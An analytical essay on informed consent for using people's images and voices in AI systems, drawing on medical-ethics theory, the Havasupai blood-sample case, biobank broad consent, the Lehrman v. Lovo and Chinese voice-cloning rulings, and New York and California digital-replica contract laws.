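Onora O'Neill argues in *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003) that complete understanding was never possible. People agree to a proposal under a particular description, and any act has many other true descriptions. A woman who agrees to "a genetic test" has not thereby agreed to a test that will reveal that her father is not her biological parent, even if it is the same test. A longer form adds descriptions but can't include them all. O'Neill thinks consent should assure people that nobody has deceived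 or coerced them, so doctors should let patients control how much information they receive and take back their consent. Her account explains what is wrong with a phrase like "improve the service". Ruth accepted the company's plans under that description but would have rejected them under a more specific one.

Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich, in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021), argue that patients don't have to understand everything doctors must disclose. Disclosure matters because a doctor who withholds important facts takes wrongful control of the patient's decision. The patient only needs to understand that someone is asking for her permission, how to give or refuse it, and what she would be permitting. On their view, a patient whose mind wandered while the doctor explained the side effects may still have given valid consent, though she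 would not have if the doctor had left the side effects out.

Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer move further from Faden and Beauchamp in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011). They think consent depends on fair dealing between the parties. A researcher may go ahead if she has treated the participant fairly and responded reasonably to the participant's expression of consent, even if the participant did not autonomously authorise the research. The researcher is owed fairness too. If she explains a trial clearly, checks for confusion and gets a signature, she has done what anyone could reasonably ask, and it would be unfair to blame her for a misunderstanding she could not detect.

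One worry about the fair-dealing view is that it explains why the researcher is not to blame but doesn't show that the participant gave permission. Hurd made this distinction in the case of the woman with the outstretched arm. Miller and Wertheimer can answer that consent is a practice people use to deal with one another, and that it would be of little use to either side if nobody could rely on clear signs.

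The theories disagree most sharply about people who ignore a good explanation. Suppose Ruth's company had shown her a separate screen with a generated picture of her holding the shampoo, a plain sentence about selling such pictures, and yes and no buttons of equal size. Ruth is in a hurry and presses yes without looking. For Faden and Beauchamp, she has not authorised the advertisements. Millum and Bromwich would ask whether she realised the company was requesting permission to use her picture. Miller and Wertheimer could say that the company may rely on her answer, provided it did not design the screen to be skipped.

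None of these views justifies what the company did, because it did not disclose the advertisements in words Ruth could have recognised. Fair dealing requires Ruth to understand less than the other accounts do, so the validity of her consent depends much more on how the company behaved.

The law requires something closer to fair dealing than to a guarantee that the patient understands. A British doctor must take "reasonable care to ensure that the patient is aware" of material risks. She can meet that duty even if the patient fails to take them in. But the UK Supreme Court warned that she does not meet it by bombarding the patient with technical detail or routinely demanding a signature.

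### The Havasupai blood samples

Research on stored samples is a closer match to AI training than surgery is. A surgeon asks for permission to do one operation, but people hand over a sample once and researchers may find new uses for it years later.

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 one of them asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to look into the tribe's high rate of diabetes. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her the Havasupai would probably not be interested, but she almost immediately applied for a grant to study it. This account comes from *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), in which the Arizona Court of Appeals viewed the facts in the tribe's favour because there had been no trial.

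University researchers took blood from more than 200 members of the Havasupai tribe between 1990 and 1992. *Genetic Research among the Havasupai* (Sterling, 2011) reports that about 100 members signed a form allowing the university to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Most of them had not finished high school, and for many English was a second language. They believed they were giving blood for diabetes research. The researchers soon concluded that genes did not explain the tribe's diabetes, but they and others kept using the samples and published work on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. The migration research contradicted the tribe's belief that its people originated in the Grand Canyon.

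At a graduate student's dissertation defence in 2003, Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, asked how he had obtained the donors' permission and got an equivocal answer. The tribe then banished the university from its reservation and sued. According to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (2009), a federal judge dismissed the individual members' claims that they had not given informed consent. Other claims survived, and in 2010 the university settled. It paid $700,000 to 41 members, returned the blood, and agreed to help with scholarships and funding for a clinic. Markow denied wrongdoing and pointed out that an ethics committee had approved the genetic studies and the participants had signed the forms.

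No court decided whether the consent covered the later studies. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, observed that the settlement left a difficult question open for genetic researchers. In Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*, Kelly Lowenberg argues that the form's wording, which referred to "disorders", would permit the additional research, but that a form is only evidence of what the two sides agreed. She seems right about the wording for schizophrenia research, but it is hard to see how "disorders" covers research on migration across the Bering Strait. Her more important point is that the conversations around the form also count. If researchers talk to people about diabetes and then give them a form about "disorders", those people can reasonably think they have agreed only to diabetes research.

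Lowenberg suggests letting donors choose between any research, diabetes research only, and no further research. A donor's choice is much better evidence of what she wants, and having to choose prompts her to ask questions. An AI company could similarly ask for separate consent to use photographs in a model that sorts members' albums and in one that generates new pictures of people.

Caplan and Moreno, in *Havasu 'Baaja informed consent*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the dispute. They suggested that scientists might give up the framework of informed consent and ask people to donate samples as a gift, as organ donors do. Donors would then have no further control over their samples, and researchers could separate the samples from the donors' identities. Asking for a gift would at least make clear how much the donor was giving up. But removing names would not have helped the Havasupai,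 because the papers were about the tribe as a whole. It would help even less with a voice model, which is useful because it sounds like a particular person.

### Broad consent for biobanks

Biobanks, which store samples and health information for future research, often ask donors for broad consent, which permits later studies that the form describes only in general terms. In the United States, the rules for broad consent are in the Common Rule, a federal policy on research with human participants that many agencies share.

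Officials revised the federal policy on human research subjects in 2017. They had proposed requiring consent even for research on samples without names but dropped the idea, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). The revised rule lets researchers seek broad consent instead of ordinary informed consent for identifiable samples and information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2019) limits this option to storage, maintenance and later research use.

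Broad consent comes with conditions that standard-form terms usually lack. The form must describe the types of research well enough for a reasonable person to expect that the consent would permit them. Unless the researchers plan to give donors details of each study, the form must also warn donors that they will not hear about particular studies and might have refused some of them. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Elements of Broad Consent*, people who refuse must not lose any benefit they are otherwise entitled to. Photobucket, by contrast, told users that they would lose their albums if they refused its biometric policy.

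When researchers rely on broad consent, an institutional review board, the committee that checks the ethics of research, must confirm that a later study falls within the scope of that consent (Congressional Research Service, 2017). If a person refuses broad consent, the board cannot later waive the need for consent. The rule does not specify whether silence counts as refusal (Bloomberg Law, *SACHRP Releases Guidance on Broad Consent Under Revised Common Rule*).

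These protections are easy to avoid. The University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* says the university does not plan to use broad consent because researchers would need a sophisticated system to track who had agreed to what. Researchers can instead ask for consent to a specific study, ask the review board to waive consent, or remove the identifiers. So an American scientist who takes the names off old blood samples may not need to ask anybody. AI companies could fairly object to being held to a rule that medical researchers can avoid.

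Donors' understanding of broad consent is uneven. *Secondary research use of personal medical data* (Richter, Borzikowsky and colleagues, 2020) compared 254 German outpatients with 5,258 Dutch patients who had read a hypothetical consent form.

| What patients understood about broad consent | German patients | Dutch patients |
|---|---|---|
| The scientific scope of later use | 46.1% | 54.1% |
| Possible use by outside researchers | 31.9% | 59.0% |
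| The right to withdraw | 64.6% | 76.8% |

Among the Dutch patients who had earlier given their views on research use of their data, 92.3% were willing to give broad consent, but their willingness depended a good deal on who would benefit. Only 28.8% of all the Dutch respondents fully approved of uses outside academic research, such as commercial drugs and apps. In a German survey, 78.8% supported donating health data to research, but only 16.6% of those supporters would share it with industry. People who trust a university hospital with their data have not necessarily agreed to let a company have it, and they may not realize that a company could get it. In *Incorporating biobanking into the future of healthcare*, a survey at a Canadian hospital, 87% of biobank participants recalled agreeing to donate samples, but only 20% recalled that for-profit drug companies might use them.

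People who give broad consent can also lose the trust it relies on. *If you give them your little finger* reports interviews with people who had left a large Norwegian biobank. One withdrew after realising that the researchers did not know what they would use the samples for. Another wanted the biobank to ask again from time to time, and said, "I haven’t given them my blood, they’ve just got a licence."

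### What a voice licence would have to disclose

Suppose an AI company offers Ruth $500 to record an hour of speech so that its customers can generate narration in her voice. If the company had to meet the standard in *Montgomery*, it would have to tell her roughly the following.

| What a doctor would explain | What the company would explain |
|---|---|
| The procedure | The company will build a model that can say any sentence in her voice, including sentences she never recorded. |
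| Its purpose | Which customers may use the model, for what kinds of material and for how long, and whether the company can sell the licence. |
| Likely drawbacks | She may hear herself advertising products she dislikes, and clients may use the model instead of hiring her. |
| Rare but serious risks | Somebody may use the voice to defraud her family, or to make sexual or political recordings. |
| Permanent effects | The company can stop generating new speech but cannot recall copies, and may be unable to remove her voice from models it has already trained. |
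| Alternatives | She could license one project, approve each script, or read the narration herself. |
| Refusal | Whether she would lose anything besides the $500. |

The company would have to disclose the risk of fraud even if it is rare, because being unable to prove to your mother that you did not phone her for money is a serious harm. It could leave out what nearly everyone knows, such as the fact that people can copy a sound file.

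Ruth's own circumstances also matter. If she tells the company that she is hiding from a violent former husband, the chance that he will recognise her voice in an advertisement becomes material, even though few other speakers would care. A fixed form cannot cover this by itself, so the company would have to ask a question such as "Are there any uses of your voice that would cause you problems?" and have somebody read the answers.

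A surgeon can often estimate a risk from thousands of earlier operations, but the company has no comparable figure for how often criminals misuse licensed voices, and any figure might be out of date within a year. It can still describe how bad the harm would be and admit that it does not know how likely the harm is. Under *Canterbury*, judges assess disclosure by what the doctor knew or should have known at the time, so the company would not have to predict inventions nobody had thought of. But if it wanted permission to use the voice with those inventions too, it should have to say so, much as a biobank does. Whether a voice contract covers uses it does not mention is a separate dispute.

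### How far the medical comparison holds

Surgery can paralyse someone, whereas training a model on a photograph leaves its subject physically unharmed, which justifies demanding more from surgeons. Medical consent is still relevant to AI, because the Havasupai objected to what researchers did with their blood long after it was drawn. The harm was to their privacy and their account of who they were, which is closer to what people fear from AI systems that use their likeness.

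Doctors also have a professional duty to their patients. Robinson based the duty to disclose partly on a patient's trust, which he thought created obligations beyond those in an ordinary commercial deal. Ruth does not expect a photo-sharing company to look after her, so the company can argue that it owes her less information. But a surgeon's duties also protect patients who understand nothing, since a surgeon may not perform a useless operation even if the consent form allows it. Ruth has less protection of that kind, so she needs the information more. She also depends on the company for it, because nobody else knows what it plans to do with her pictures.

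Scale is a more serious difficulty. If a service with 100 million members gave each of them a ten-minute conversation, it would need nearly 17 million hours, or more than 8,000 people working full time for a year. When the UK Supreme Court faced a smaller version of this objection, that doctors do not have time to discuss risks, it replied that the law has to make hurried doctors pause. This reply works for Ruth's voice licence, since a company that pays people to record for an hour can also spend ten minutes talking to them. It is much less convincing for training on millions of ordinary uploads, where a short notice that most members will see is probably the most anyone can expect.

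The average member probably has little at stake, as the company may point out, but if impersonation seriously harms one member in 100,000, that is still 1,000 people on a service of this size. Medicine does not require a long discussion of every small risk, however. A nurse who wants to take a patient's pulse just asks for her wrist. The material-risk test would similarly let a company be brief about a model that straightens crooked photographs, but would require a proper explanation if the company sells its members' likenesses.

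Research handles later, unknown uses of data through review by people other than those who want the data, which most AI products lack. An ethics board can ask whether a new study fits what donors agreed to. At Ruth's company, the people who want to sell an advertisement decide whether "improve the service" covers it. Ethics boards make mistakes, and one approved the genetic research on the Havasupai. But the comparison suggests that if a company cannot say what it will do with people's data, somebody independent should check what it later does.

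AI companies could reasonably object that medicine often misses its own standard. If hospitals with trained staff cannot get people to understand what they are agreeing to, it seems unfair to demand that a photo service do so. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska think patients in ordinary care probably understand even less than trial participants, because researchers tend to explain things more thoroughly. A review of biobank studies, *Research participants’ perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, describes an American study in which 25% of participants did not recall signing a consent form, and a Swedish one in which only 31.6% knew they could withdraw.

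Hospitals can help patients understand what they are consenting to by using more specific forms. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* reviews forms written for one operation instead of for surgery in general. Among 160 orthopaedic patients in a British project, understanding rose from 57–58% with the standard form to 81–82% when staff added a specific one. The gains in other studies were smaller, and in a randomised trial, a form for prostate surgery improved patients' estimates of one risk but not of the likely benefit. Specific forms don't remove all confusion, but they show that some of it comes from the wording and can be fixed.

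The objection is also stronger against requiring understanding than against requiring disclosure. Nobody can guarantee that Ruth will understand a voice licence, but the company can tell her that its customers can make her voice say anything. And when a trial participant misunderstands, she still has a doctor who must look after her and a board that can stop the study. If an AI company wants to be excused for its members' poor understanding, as hospitals often are, it should have to offer them similar protection.

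## Two voice-cloning cases and the scope of consent

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are New York voice actors who took small jobs through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers. Before handing over recordings of their voices, each asked what the buyer would do with them. The buyer reassured them and then, they allege, cloned their voices and sold the clones by subscription. Their lawsuit concerns the scope of a consent that the two sides had discussed. In a Chinese case decided the year before, the company that cloned a speaker's voice had never asked the speaker for consent.

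### What the buyer told the actors

In October 2019, a Fiverr user called "tomlsg" offered Sage a job. When she asked about the purpose, the user replied that the recordings were test scripts for radio advertisements and "will only be consumed internally, so will not require rights of any sort". She asked for confirmation that nobody would broadcast them, and the user gave the same answer. She delivered the recordings for $400. In May 2020, "User25199087" hired Lehrman to make recordings for what the user described as internal academic research. Lehrman asked for assurances that the scripts would be used only for that project and that nobody would reuse them in a different order. The user gave him both assurances, and he received $1,200.

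The buyer was Lovo, a company whose software, Genny, reads customers' text aloud in synthetic voices. Lovo's lawyers later identified Lehrman's contact as an employee, and the actors say Sage's contact was Tom Lee, a co-founder. In July 2023 the two actors heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. The voice was "Kyle Snow", which Lovo offered to subscribers and which the actors believe was the software's default. They then found Sage's clone on sale as "Sally Coleman". In 2020 Lovo had played Sage's real recording next to the clone in a pitch to investors, and posted the presentation on YouTube. When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo answered that its use was "fully permissioned", that the two voices sold very little, and that it had removed them anyway. The actors say the voices remained available.

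This account comes from Judge J. Paul Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025) in *Lehrman v. Lovo*, which decided which of the actors' claims could go ahead. The actors have not yet proved their allegations, which a judge assumes are true at that stage, but Lovo did not dispute that its agents sent the messages.

### The two roles of Fiverr's terms

Lovo relied on Fiverr's terms of service for its claimed right to use the recordings. The terms' general rule gives a paying buyer all the intellectual property rights in the finished work. But the next paragraph, on voice-overs, gives buyers only "basic rights", which let them use a recording forever and for any purpose except commercials and radio, television and internet advertising spots. A buyer who wants to promote a product has to pay for an extra package, and Lovo conceded that it had not bought one. Oetken found it at least plausible that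 the voice-over paragraph overrides the general rule. On that reading, the actors kept their copyrights and Lovo received a limited licence.

Lovo also argued that the actors had no enforceable contracts restricting it. New York requires a signed writing for agreements that the parties cannot complete within a year, and the promises to Lehrman and Sage had no end date. Oetken answered that a chat message counts as writing and a screen name can serve as a signature. If the messages left out something essential, such as who the parties were, Fiverr's terms, which Lovo relied on for its licence, might supply it. Oetken added in a footnote that it would be odd for Lovo to deny that the terms were binding, since they were "the only plausible basis" for its rights. He wrote that if neither the terms nor the messages counted, Lovo had essentially stolen the recordings.

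The breadth of the voice-over paragraph matters most for training. Lovo argued that "any purpose" except advertising includes building an AI model, which is a decent argument on the wording alone. Oetken rejected it for now because the actors had plausibly alleged that the messages overrode the terms. The actors said that academic voice research is a recognised field that does not include making commercial models. In Sage's case, Oetken thought it self-evident that recording test scripts for radio advertisements does not involve making a commercial model either.

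An actor who took the same job without asking questions would have had only Fiverr's paragraph to rely on, and might have unknowingly licensed the training. That seems a poor reason for two people in the same position to have given different permissions, but Dougherty's account of scope roughly implies it, since he looks to the available evidence of what a person meant to permit. Lovo had excellent evidence of this in the actors' written questions.

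Oetken left some questions about the documents for later. He did not know whether the parties had accepted Fiverr's terms before or after they exchanged the messages, which could affect how the terms and messages should be read together. He also did not decide whether clicking to accept a website's terms counts as the signed writing that federal law requires to transfer a copyright, though he noted that one federal appeals court had suggested it might not.

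### Which claims survived

| Claim | Result in July 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The messages plausibly limited what Lovo could do |
| Commercial use of a voice without written consent | Survived | New York's statute covers recognisable digital clones |
| Misleading Lovo's customers | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers full commercial rights |
| Copyright in Sage's original recording | Survived | Lovo used it to promote its product |
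| Copyright, for training | Fell, but the actors could try again | The complaint never explained what training involves |
| Copyright, for speech by the clones | Fell | Copyright in a recording does not cover imitations of its sound |
| Federal trademark and false advertising law | Fell | The actors sold their voices as a service, not a brand, and had not identified the kind of falsehood the law covers |
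| Fraud | Fell | It repeated the contract claim, and the actors had not alleged the kind of loss that counts |

Under the copyright rulings, rights in a recording are largely separate from rights in the voice on it. Federal copyright law lets anyone make a new recording that imitates an old one, however closely, and Oetken applied this rule to imitations by machines as well as by people. The clone, "Sally Coleman," says sentences that Sage never recorded, so it does not copy her recording. By the same logic, a buyer who owns every right in a recording still does not own the speaker's voice.

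Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law protect the voice itself by requiring a business to get a living person's written consent before using their name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade. Lovo pointed out that when legislators added digital replicas to the law, they mentioned only dead people. Oetken replied that New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image can be a portrait, so legislators had no need to add the living. He also ruled that Lovo could not avoid the law by giving the clones invented names.

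Lovo also argued that the actors had sued too late, because the law allows one year from first publication and Lovo had publicised the clones well over a year before the suit. But a new publication restarts the one-year period, and Genny kept making new clips, so Oetken thought the claim might still be in time. By his reasoning, each new clip is a separate use of a person's voice, even though Lovo needed the recordings only once.

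To win under section 51, the actors must show that they did not give written consent. As Oetken describes them, Lovo's objections were about timing, digital replicas, whether anyone would recognise the voices, and whether the use was commercial and in New York. He therefore did not have to decide whether a platform's standard terms could count as written consent to a clone. Fiverr's voice-over paragraph looks like a weak basis for such consent, because it covers what buyers may do with the work they receive, whereas a clone is valuable for producing speech the actor never recorded.

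### Yin v. Company A

WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, has published a summary of a Chinese voice-cloning case. The plaintiff, Yin, had made a recording for Company A, which gave it to Company B. Company B used it to build software that could read any text in Yin's voice. Company C bought that software and put it in its own product. Yin heard the voice in short videos online, traced it to Company C's product, and sued for 600,000 yuan.

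On April 23, 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that Yin's rights extended to the AI version. A synthetic voice falls under those rights if its timbre, intonation and pronunciation would lead the public, or people in the relevant field, to associate it with a particular person. None of the three companies had Yin's permission, so all three had infringed. Companies A and B were at fault and jointly owed 250,000 yuan. The court based this amount partly on the price of similar products and the number of times people had played this product.

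Company A's rights in the recording were not a defence. China's Civil Code forbids the copyright owner of a portrait to publish it without the subject's consent, and extends its protection of portraits to voices. A company may therefore be free to play a recording but not to clone the speaker. The law firm Marks & Clerk concludes from the ruling that commercial AI use of a voice needs specific, explicit authorisation, and a general copyright licence is not enough. Oetken drew a similar distinction between a recording and a voice, under quite different laws.

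Company C owed no damages because it had paid a reasonable price and had good reason to think Company B's product was authorised. But the court still ordered both companies to apologise. This seems right as a matter of consent. Company C's honest mistake excused it from blame, but Yin had still never authorised the product.

Lovo's customers may be in a worse position than Company C. Lovo told subscribers they would get full commercial rights, but Oetken observed that those who used the clones could, like Lovo, be liable to the actors under New York law. Such liability is harsh on a small business that narrated one advertisement in good faith. But it gives customers a reason to ask for proof that the speaker agreed, whereas under the Beijing rule they need only pay a normal price and have no cause for suspicion.

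### The "Meng Shuai" ruling

In December 2024 a court in Chengdu ruled against another voice actor, who said that an app's "Meng Shuai" voice was a copy of his. Marks & Clerk report that he submitted four voiceprint analyses, which put the similarity at between 88% and 95%. The developer submitted two that put it at about 65% and 63%. The court gave the analyses no weight and listened to samples instead. It agreed that the voices were similar, but found that the general public would not connect the app's voice with the actor. It said that people must tolerate "similarity of voices within reasonable limits". The actor did not appeal.

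The two Chinese rulings differ more on proof than on consent. In Yin's case, nobody disputed whose recordings had gone into the software. In the Chengdu case, the developer said it had used open-source or properly licensed material, and the court did not make it reveal its sources. The court therefore never established whether the developer had used the actor's voice, and had no reason to consider what he had permitted.

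The rulings differ on who has to recognise the voice. The Beijing court accepted recognition by people in the relevant field, while the Chengdu court required recognition by the general public, which few voice actors could show. Lehrman might well have lost in Chengdu, since the people who recognised him in "Kyle Snow" were mostly friends and colleagues. Those are also the people whose recognition matters to his income, because some of them might hire him.

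The Chengdu court reasonably worried that some people simply sound alike. Oetken raised the same concern when he dismissed the trademark claims, imagining a newcomer to the profession who happens to sound like Lehrman or Sage. But unlike that newcomer, a developer may have used someone's recordings. Only the developer knows which voices it trained on, and requiring developers to disclose this would distinguish most copies from coincidences. In June 2025 China's Supreme People's Court chose Yin's case as a "typical case", which suggests that it prefers the Beijing approach, but the Chengdu ruling stands.

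### Whether anyone can consent to unforeseeable speech

Suppose Lovo had told Lehrman the truth in 2020, and he had agreed to a clone that could say anything. Pistilli and Trevelin would still doubt that his consent was meaningful. They compare it with ordinary consent, in which a patient, for example, agrees to a particular operation by identifiable people within a limited time and has a fair idea of what may follow. A generative model has no such boundaries, and what it can say grows with every new use customers find. The developer cannot predict the clone's sentences, so it cannot disclose them. Pistilli and Trevelin call the result a "consent gap".

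They argue that the link between what a person agreed to and what people hear weakens each year, because developers keep modifying their models and generated speech can end up in other models' training data. They also describe an "autonomy trap", in which a person uses her freedom to agree to a synthetic version of herself and then has less control over how others see her. If a clone of Sage endorses a politician she dislikes, some listeners will attribute the endorsement to her whatever she says afterwards.

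The facts alleged against Lovo fit this description. One of its founders boasted that customers could make a cloned voice "say anything that you want". The actors estimate that customers may have used Lehrman's clone in hundreds of thousands of projects, which nobody could have listed for him in advance.

But people rarely foresee every act they permit. To decide sensibly, they need a fair idea of the worst that their permission allows, not a full list of what will happen. Someone who lends a neighbour her kitchen for a month does not know what he will cook, but she knows roughly what people do in kitchens and can tell him not to use the deep fryer. Similarly, a speaker could license her voice to narrate one publisher's gardening books until the end of 2028. She cannot predict the sentences, but she knows that even the worst of them will probably be harmless.

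Lehrman's messages show that people can set useful limits even when they know nothing about the technology. According to the complaint, neither he nor Sage knew what speech synthesis was. Yet he asked for a promise that nobody would reuse his script in a different order. Although he had not foreseen a clone like "Kyle Snow," that request comes close to ruling one out, because a clone produces new sentences by imitating how he spoke the old ones.

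Pistilli and Trevelin point towards a view that would allow for such limits. They cite Catherine Flick's proposal, which builds on work by Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, to treat informed consent as a waiver of normative expectations. People are normally entitled to expect that others will leave certain things alone, and consent waives only some of those expectations. On this view, Lehrman gave up the expectation that strangers would not study his recordings, but he could still expect them not to sell his voice.

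### How to draw the limits

Not every stated limit gives a speaker this protection. Fiverr's voice-over paragraph also defines a class of uses, but it does so by allowing everything except advertising. A list of exceptions protects people only against uses its drafters thought of, so uses made possible by a new technology are permitted by default. If a licence instead lists what the buyer may do, the buyer must ask again before any use nobody foresaw. New York and California now require specific descriptions of permitted uses in some contracts for digital replicas.

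The description also has to be concrete enough that both sides would usually agree on whether it covers a given script. "Gardening books" is concrete enough. "Research" is concrete enough only if the parties understand the word the same way, and Lehrman narrowed it by asking for a guarantee that covered one specific project. "Improve the service", the phrase in Ruth's terms, is too vague because a company can describe almost anything it does as an improvement.

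Some products cannot be described narrowly. If Ruth licensed her voice for a general assistant that answers whatever strangers ask, no list of topics would cover everything her voice might be used to say. Pistilli and Trevelin's argument is strongest here. But she could still understand that other people will choose the words and that some may be vile, and she might accept that for enough money. It seems too strict to say such consent can never be valid. However, the company would have to tell her this explicitly, and a clause granting rights "for any purpose" is not explicit enough.

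The actors allege that Lovo used Lehrman's recordings both to build "Kyle Snow" and to improve Genny in general. The second use raises a somewhat different problem. A speaker who agrees to general training could insist that no output be recognisable as her. Most of the output she cannot foresee would then not depict her, which would remove much of the worry about unpredictable speech. A voice actor might still worry that she is helping to build the product that replaces her. If that matters to her, the company has to disclose it separately.

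### Keeping to the limits

Pistilli and Trevelin are right that a model trained for audiobooks may be equally able to produce hate speech. This is a reason to fear that somebody will go beyond what the speaker agreed to, but her consent to the audiobooks is still valid. If Ruth's publisher sold her voice to a political campaign, the campaign would be using it without her permission, but the gardening books would be as legitimate as before.

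The fear is still well founded, because a company can keep such a promise only if it controls what its customers generate. Lovo sold subscribers a tool that read out whatever they typed. A company selling such a tool cannot honestly promise a speaker "audiobooks only" unless it also checks the text. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has made agreements with two voice companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ, that let actors opt in or out and give them some say over how their voices are used. Pistilli and Trevelin think it is unclear how much these agreements will protect anyone. Removing a voice from an existing model is even harder.

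A speaker also needs someone to hold responsible if the company breaks its promise, and Lehrman and Sage may be losing that. They filed a new complaint in July 2025 with a fuller account of training. Lovo argued in its *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the training claim was still "conclusory" and "speculative". Oetken was due to hear arguments on June 16, 2026, but on May 27 Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells the company's assets to pay its creditors. Oetken put the whole case on hold the next day.

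Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities figure is too small to plausibly include the cost of losing a class action. The Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* reports that the bankruptcy court lists the matter as a "no-asset" case, in which creditors can expect little or nothing. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, still listed the lawsuit on August 31, with no outcome.

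The bankruptcy affects the actors' chance of being paid and may affect who controls the models of their voices. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) states that the filing also stops anyone from taking possession or control of the company's property. If that property includes the voice models, Lehrman and Sage cannot simply take them back, and the trustee might sell them to a company that never promised either actor anything.

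## New York and California laws on contracts for digital replicas

Lehrman and Sage had written promises from Lovo only because they asked what the recordings were for. A performer who does not ask may sign a contract that lets a company use a digital replica of her for any purpose. New York and California now refuse to enforce some such clauses. Their laws are short, nearly identical, and quite easy for companies to satisfy.

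### When a replica clause fails

The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-302* and the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927* apply to agreements for personal or professional services. A clause in such an agreement is unenforceable, as far as it concerns new performances by a replica, only if all of the following are true:

- The clause allows a replica of the person's voice or likeness to replace work she would otherwise have done in person.
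- The clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
- The person did not have the kind of lawyer or union that the law requires.

The rest of the contract stays in force. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarises California's law as requiring a description of the uses of the replica unless a lawyer or union represented the person.

Suppose a publisher hires Ruth to narrate a gardening book. The contract also lets the publisher use a clone of her voice for later work instead of hiring her again. The table shows four versions of that clause.

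| Uses described in the clause | Ruth's representation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Any purpose the publisher chooses" | None | Unenforceable |
| "Any purpose the publisher chooses" | A lawyer negotiated the replica rights, and Ruth signed a clear statement of the terms | Survives |
| "Narrating the publisher's next two gardening books, until the end of 2028" | None | Survives |
| "Narrating the publisher's next two gardening books, until the end of 2028" | A lawyer negotiated the replica rights, and Ruth signed a clear statement of the terms | Survives |

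Having a lawyer doesn't change what the vague clause permits or help Ruth foresee what her clone will say. But the legislators required only a lawyer's help or a specific description, not both, so the specific clause survives even if nobody explained it to her. The publisher also doesn't have to warn her about the risks, as it would under the standard in *Montgomery*.

Both laws mention clear and conspicuous terms only in their provisions on lawyers. If Ruth has no lawyer, the publisher can apparently put its specific description in small print on page nine. This seems backwards, because a person without a lawyer is most likely to miss it.

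The condition about replaced work could also create a loophole. A clone might greet 100,000 customers by name, which no narrator would have done in person, and the publisher could argue that the laws do not apply. If courts accepted this argument, a company would be safer the further its use of the clone went beyond Ruth's ordinary work. It would be better to read the laws as applying whenever the clone does the kind of work that people hire her to do.

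### Uses consistent with the original work

A vague clause can be enforceable even if no lawyer or union represented the person, as long as the uses are consistent with the contract for the person's services and with the fundamental character of the original recording or photography. If Ruth mispronounces "cotoneaster" in chapter three, the publisher can have her clone say it correctly. The publisher could not rely on this exception to have the clone narrate a violent thriller.

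A second gardening book is a harder case. It resembles the first in character, but if the publisher hired Ruth for one book, narrating another goes beyond the contract. The publisher would have a better argument if it had hired her for "narration services for our gardening list". A broad job description may therefore give a company some of what a broad replica clause could not. A commentary in the Daily Journal notes that broad descriptions can survive under this exception, and concludes that section 927 "generally raises more questions than it answers".

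If a clause covers both the correction and the thriller, a court could probably enforce it for the correction and refuse to enforce it for the thriller, because both laws apply to the clause only "as it relates to a new performance".

### Who counts as adequate representation

In California, a lawyer counts only if she negotiated the licence of the person's replica rights on that person's behalf. A lawyer who discussed only the fee would not count, nor would an agent who is not a lawyer. The person must also have signed or initialled a document that states the commercial terms clearly and conspicuously. A union counts if it represents workers who do the proposed work and its collective agreement expressly addresses the uses of digital replicas. Neither state sets minimum terms for that agreement, so one with weak protections would qualify.

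New York's rule on unions is the same, but its rule on lawyers has a confusing extra "not". A vague clause fails if the person was not represented by a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights "and the licensing terms are not stated clearly and conspicuously" in a separately signed document or section. Read literally, both must be true for the clause to fail, so a New York publisher could do without the lawyer by printing "We may use a replica of your voice for any purpose" in bold and having Ruth sign beside it. The legislators more likely meant to require both a lawyer and clear terms, as California does, so a cautious company will provide for both.

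The states also define replicas differently. New York's law covers a simulation so close that a layperson could not readily tell it from the real voice or likeness. California's covers a highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as the person. A clone of Ruth's voice with a faint robotic tone might meet California's definition but not New York's, because listeners would recognise her but could tell the voice was artificial. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Contracts against public policy* (2024) shows that the California bill still used New York's test that summer.

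California's law applies to new performances recorded from January 1, 2025, regardless of when the person signed the contract. An actor who signed away her voice "for all purposes" in 2015 can challenge a performance that a company generates today. This rule is more generous to performers than unconscionability, which American courts judge by the circumstances when the parties made the contract.

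Neither law entitles anyone to damages, so Ruth would need a separate claim for those, as she would after a finding of unconscionability.

### Why ordinary terms of service fall outside

The photo-sharing service's terms are not an agreement for Ruth's personal or professional services, because the company provided a service to her and she did not agree to work for it. The shampoo advertisement probably did not replace anything she would have done in person either, since she was never a model. Even a very vague replica clause in those terms would not breach either law, so Ruth would have to rely on unconscionability or her right of publicity.

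The laws apply to freelancers because they cover an individual's agreement with "any other person", not only with an employer. They may also apply to some standard terms. For example, Fiverr's paragraph on voice-overs helps set the terms of individual jobs between actors and buyers. If a buyer relied on such a paragraph for permission to replace an actor with a clone, the actor could argue that it was part of a contract for her services.

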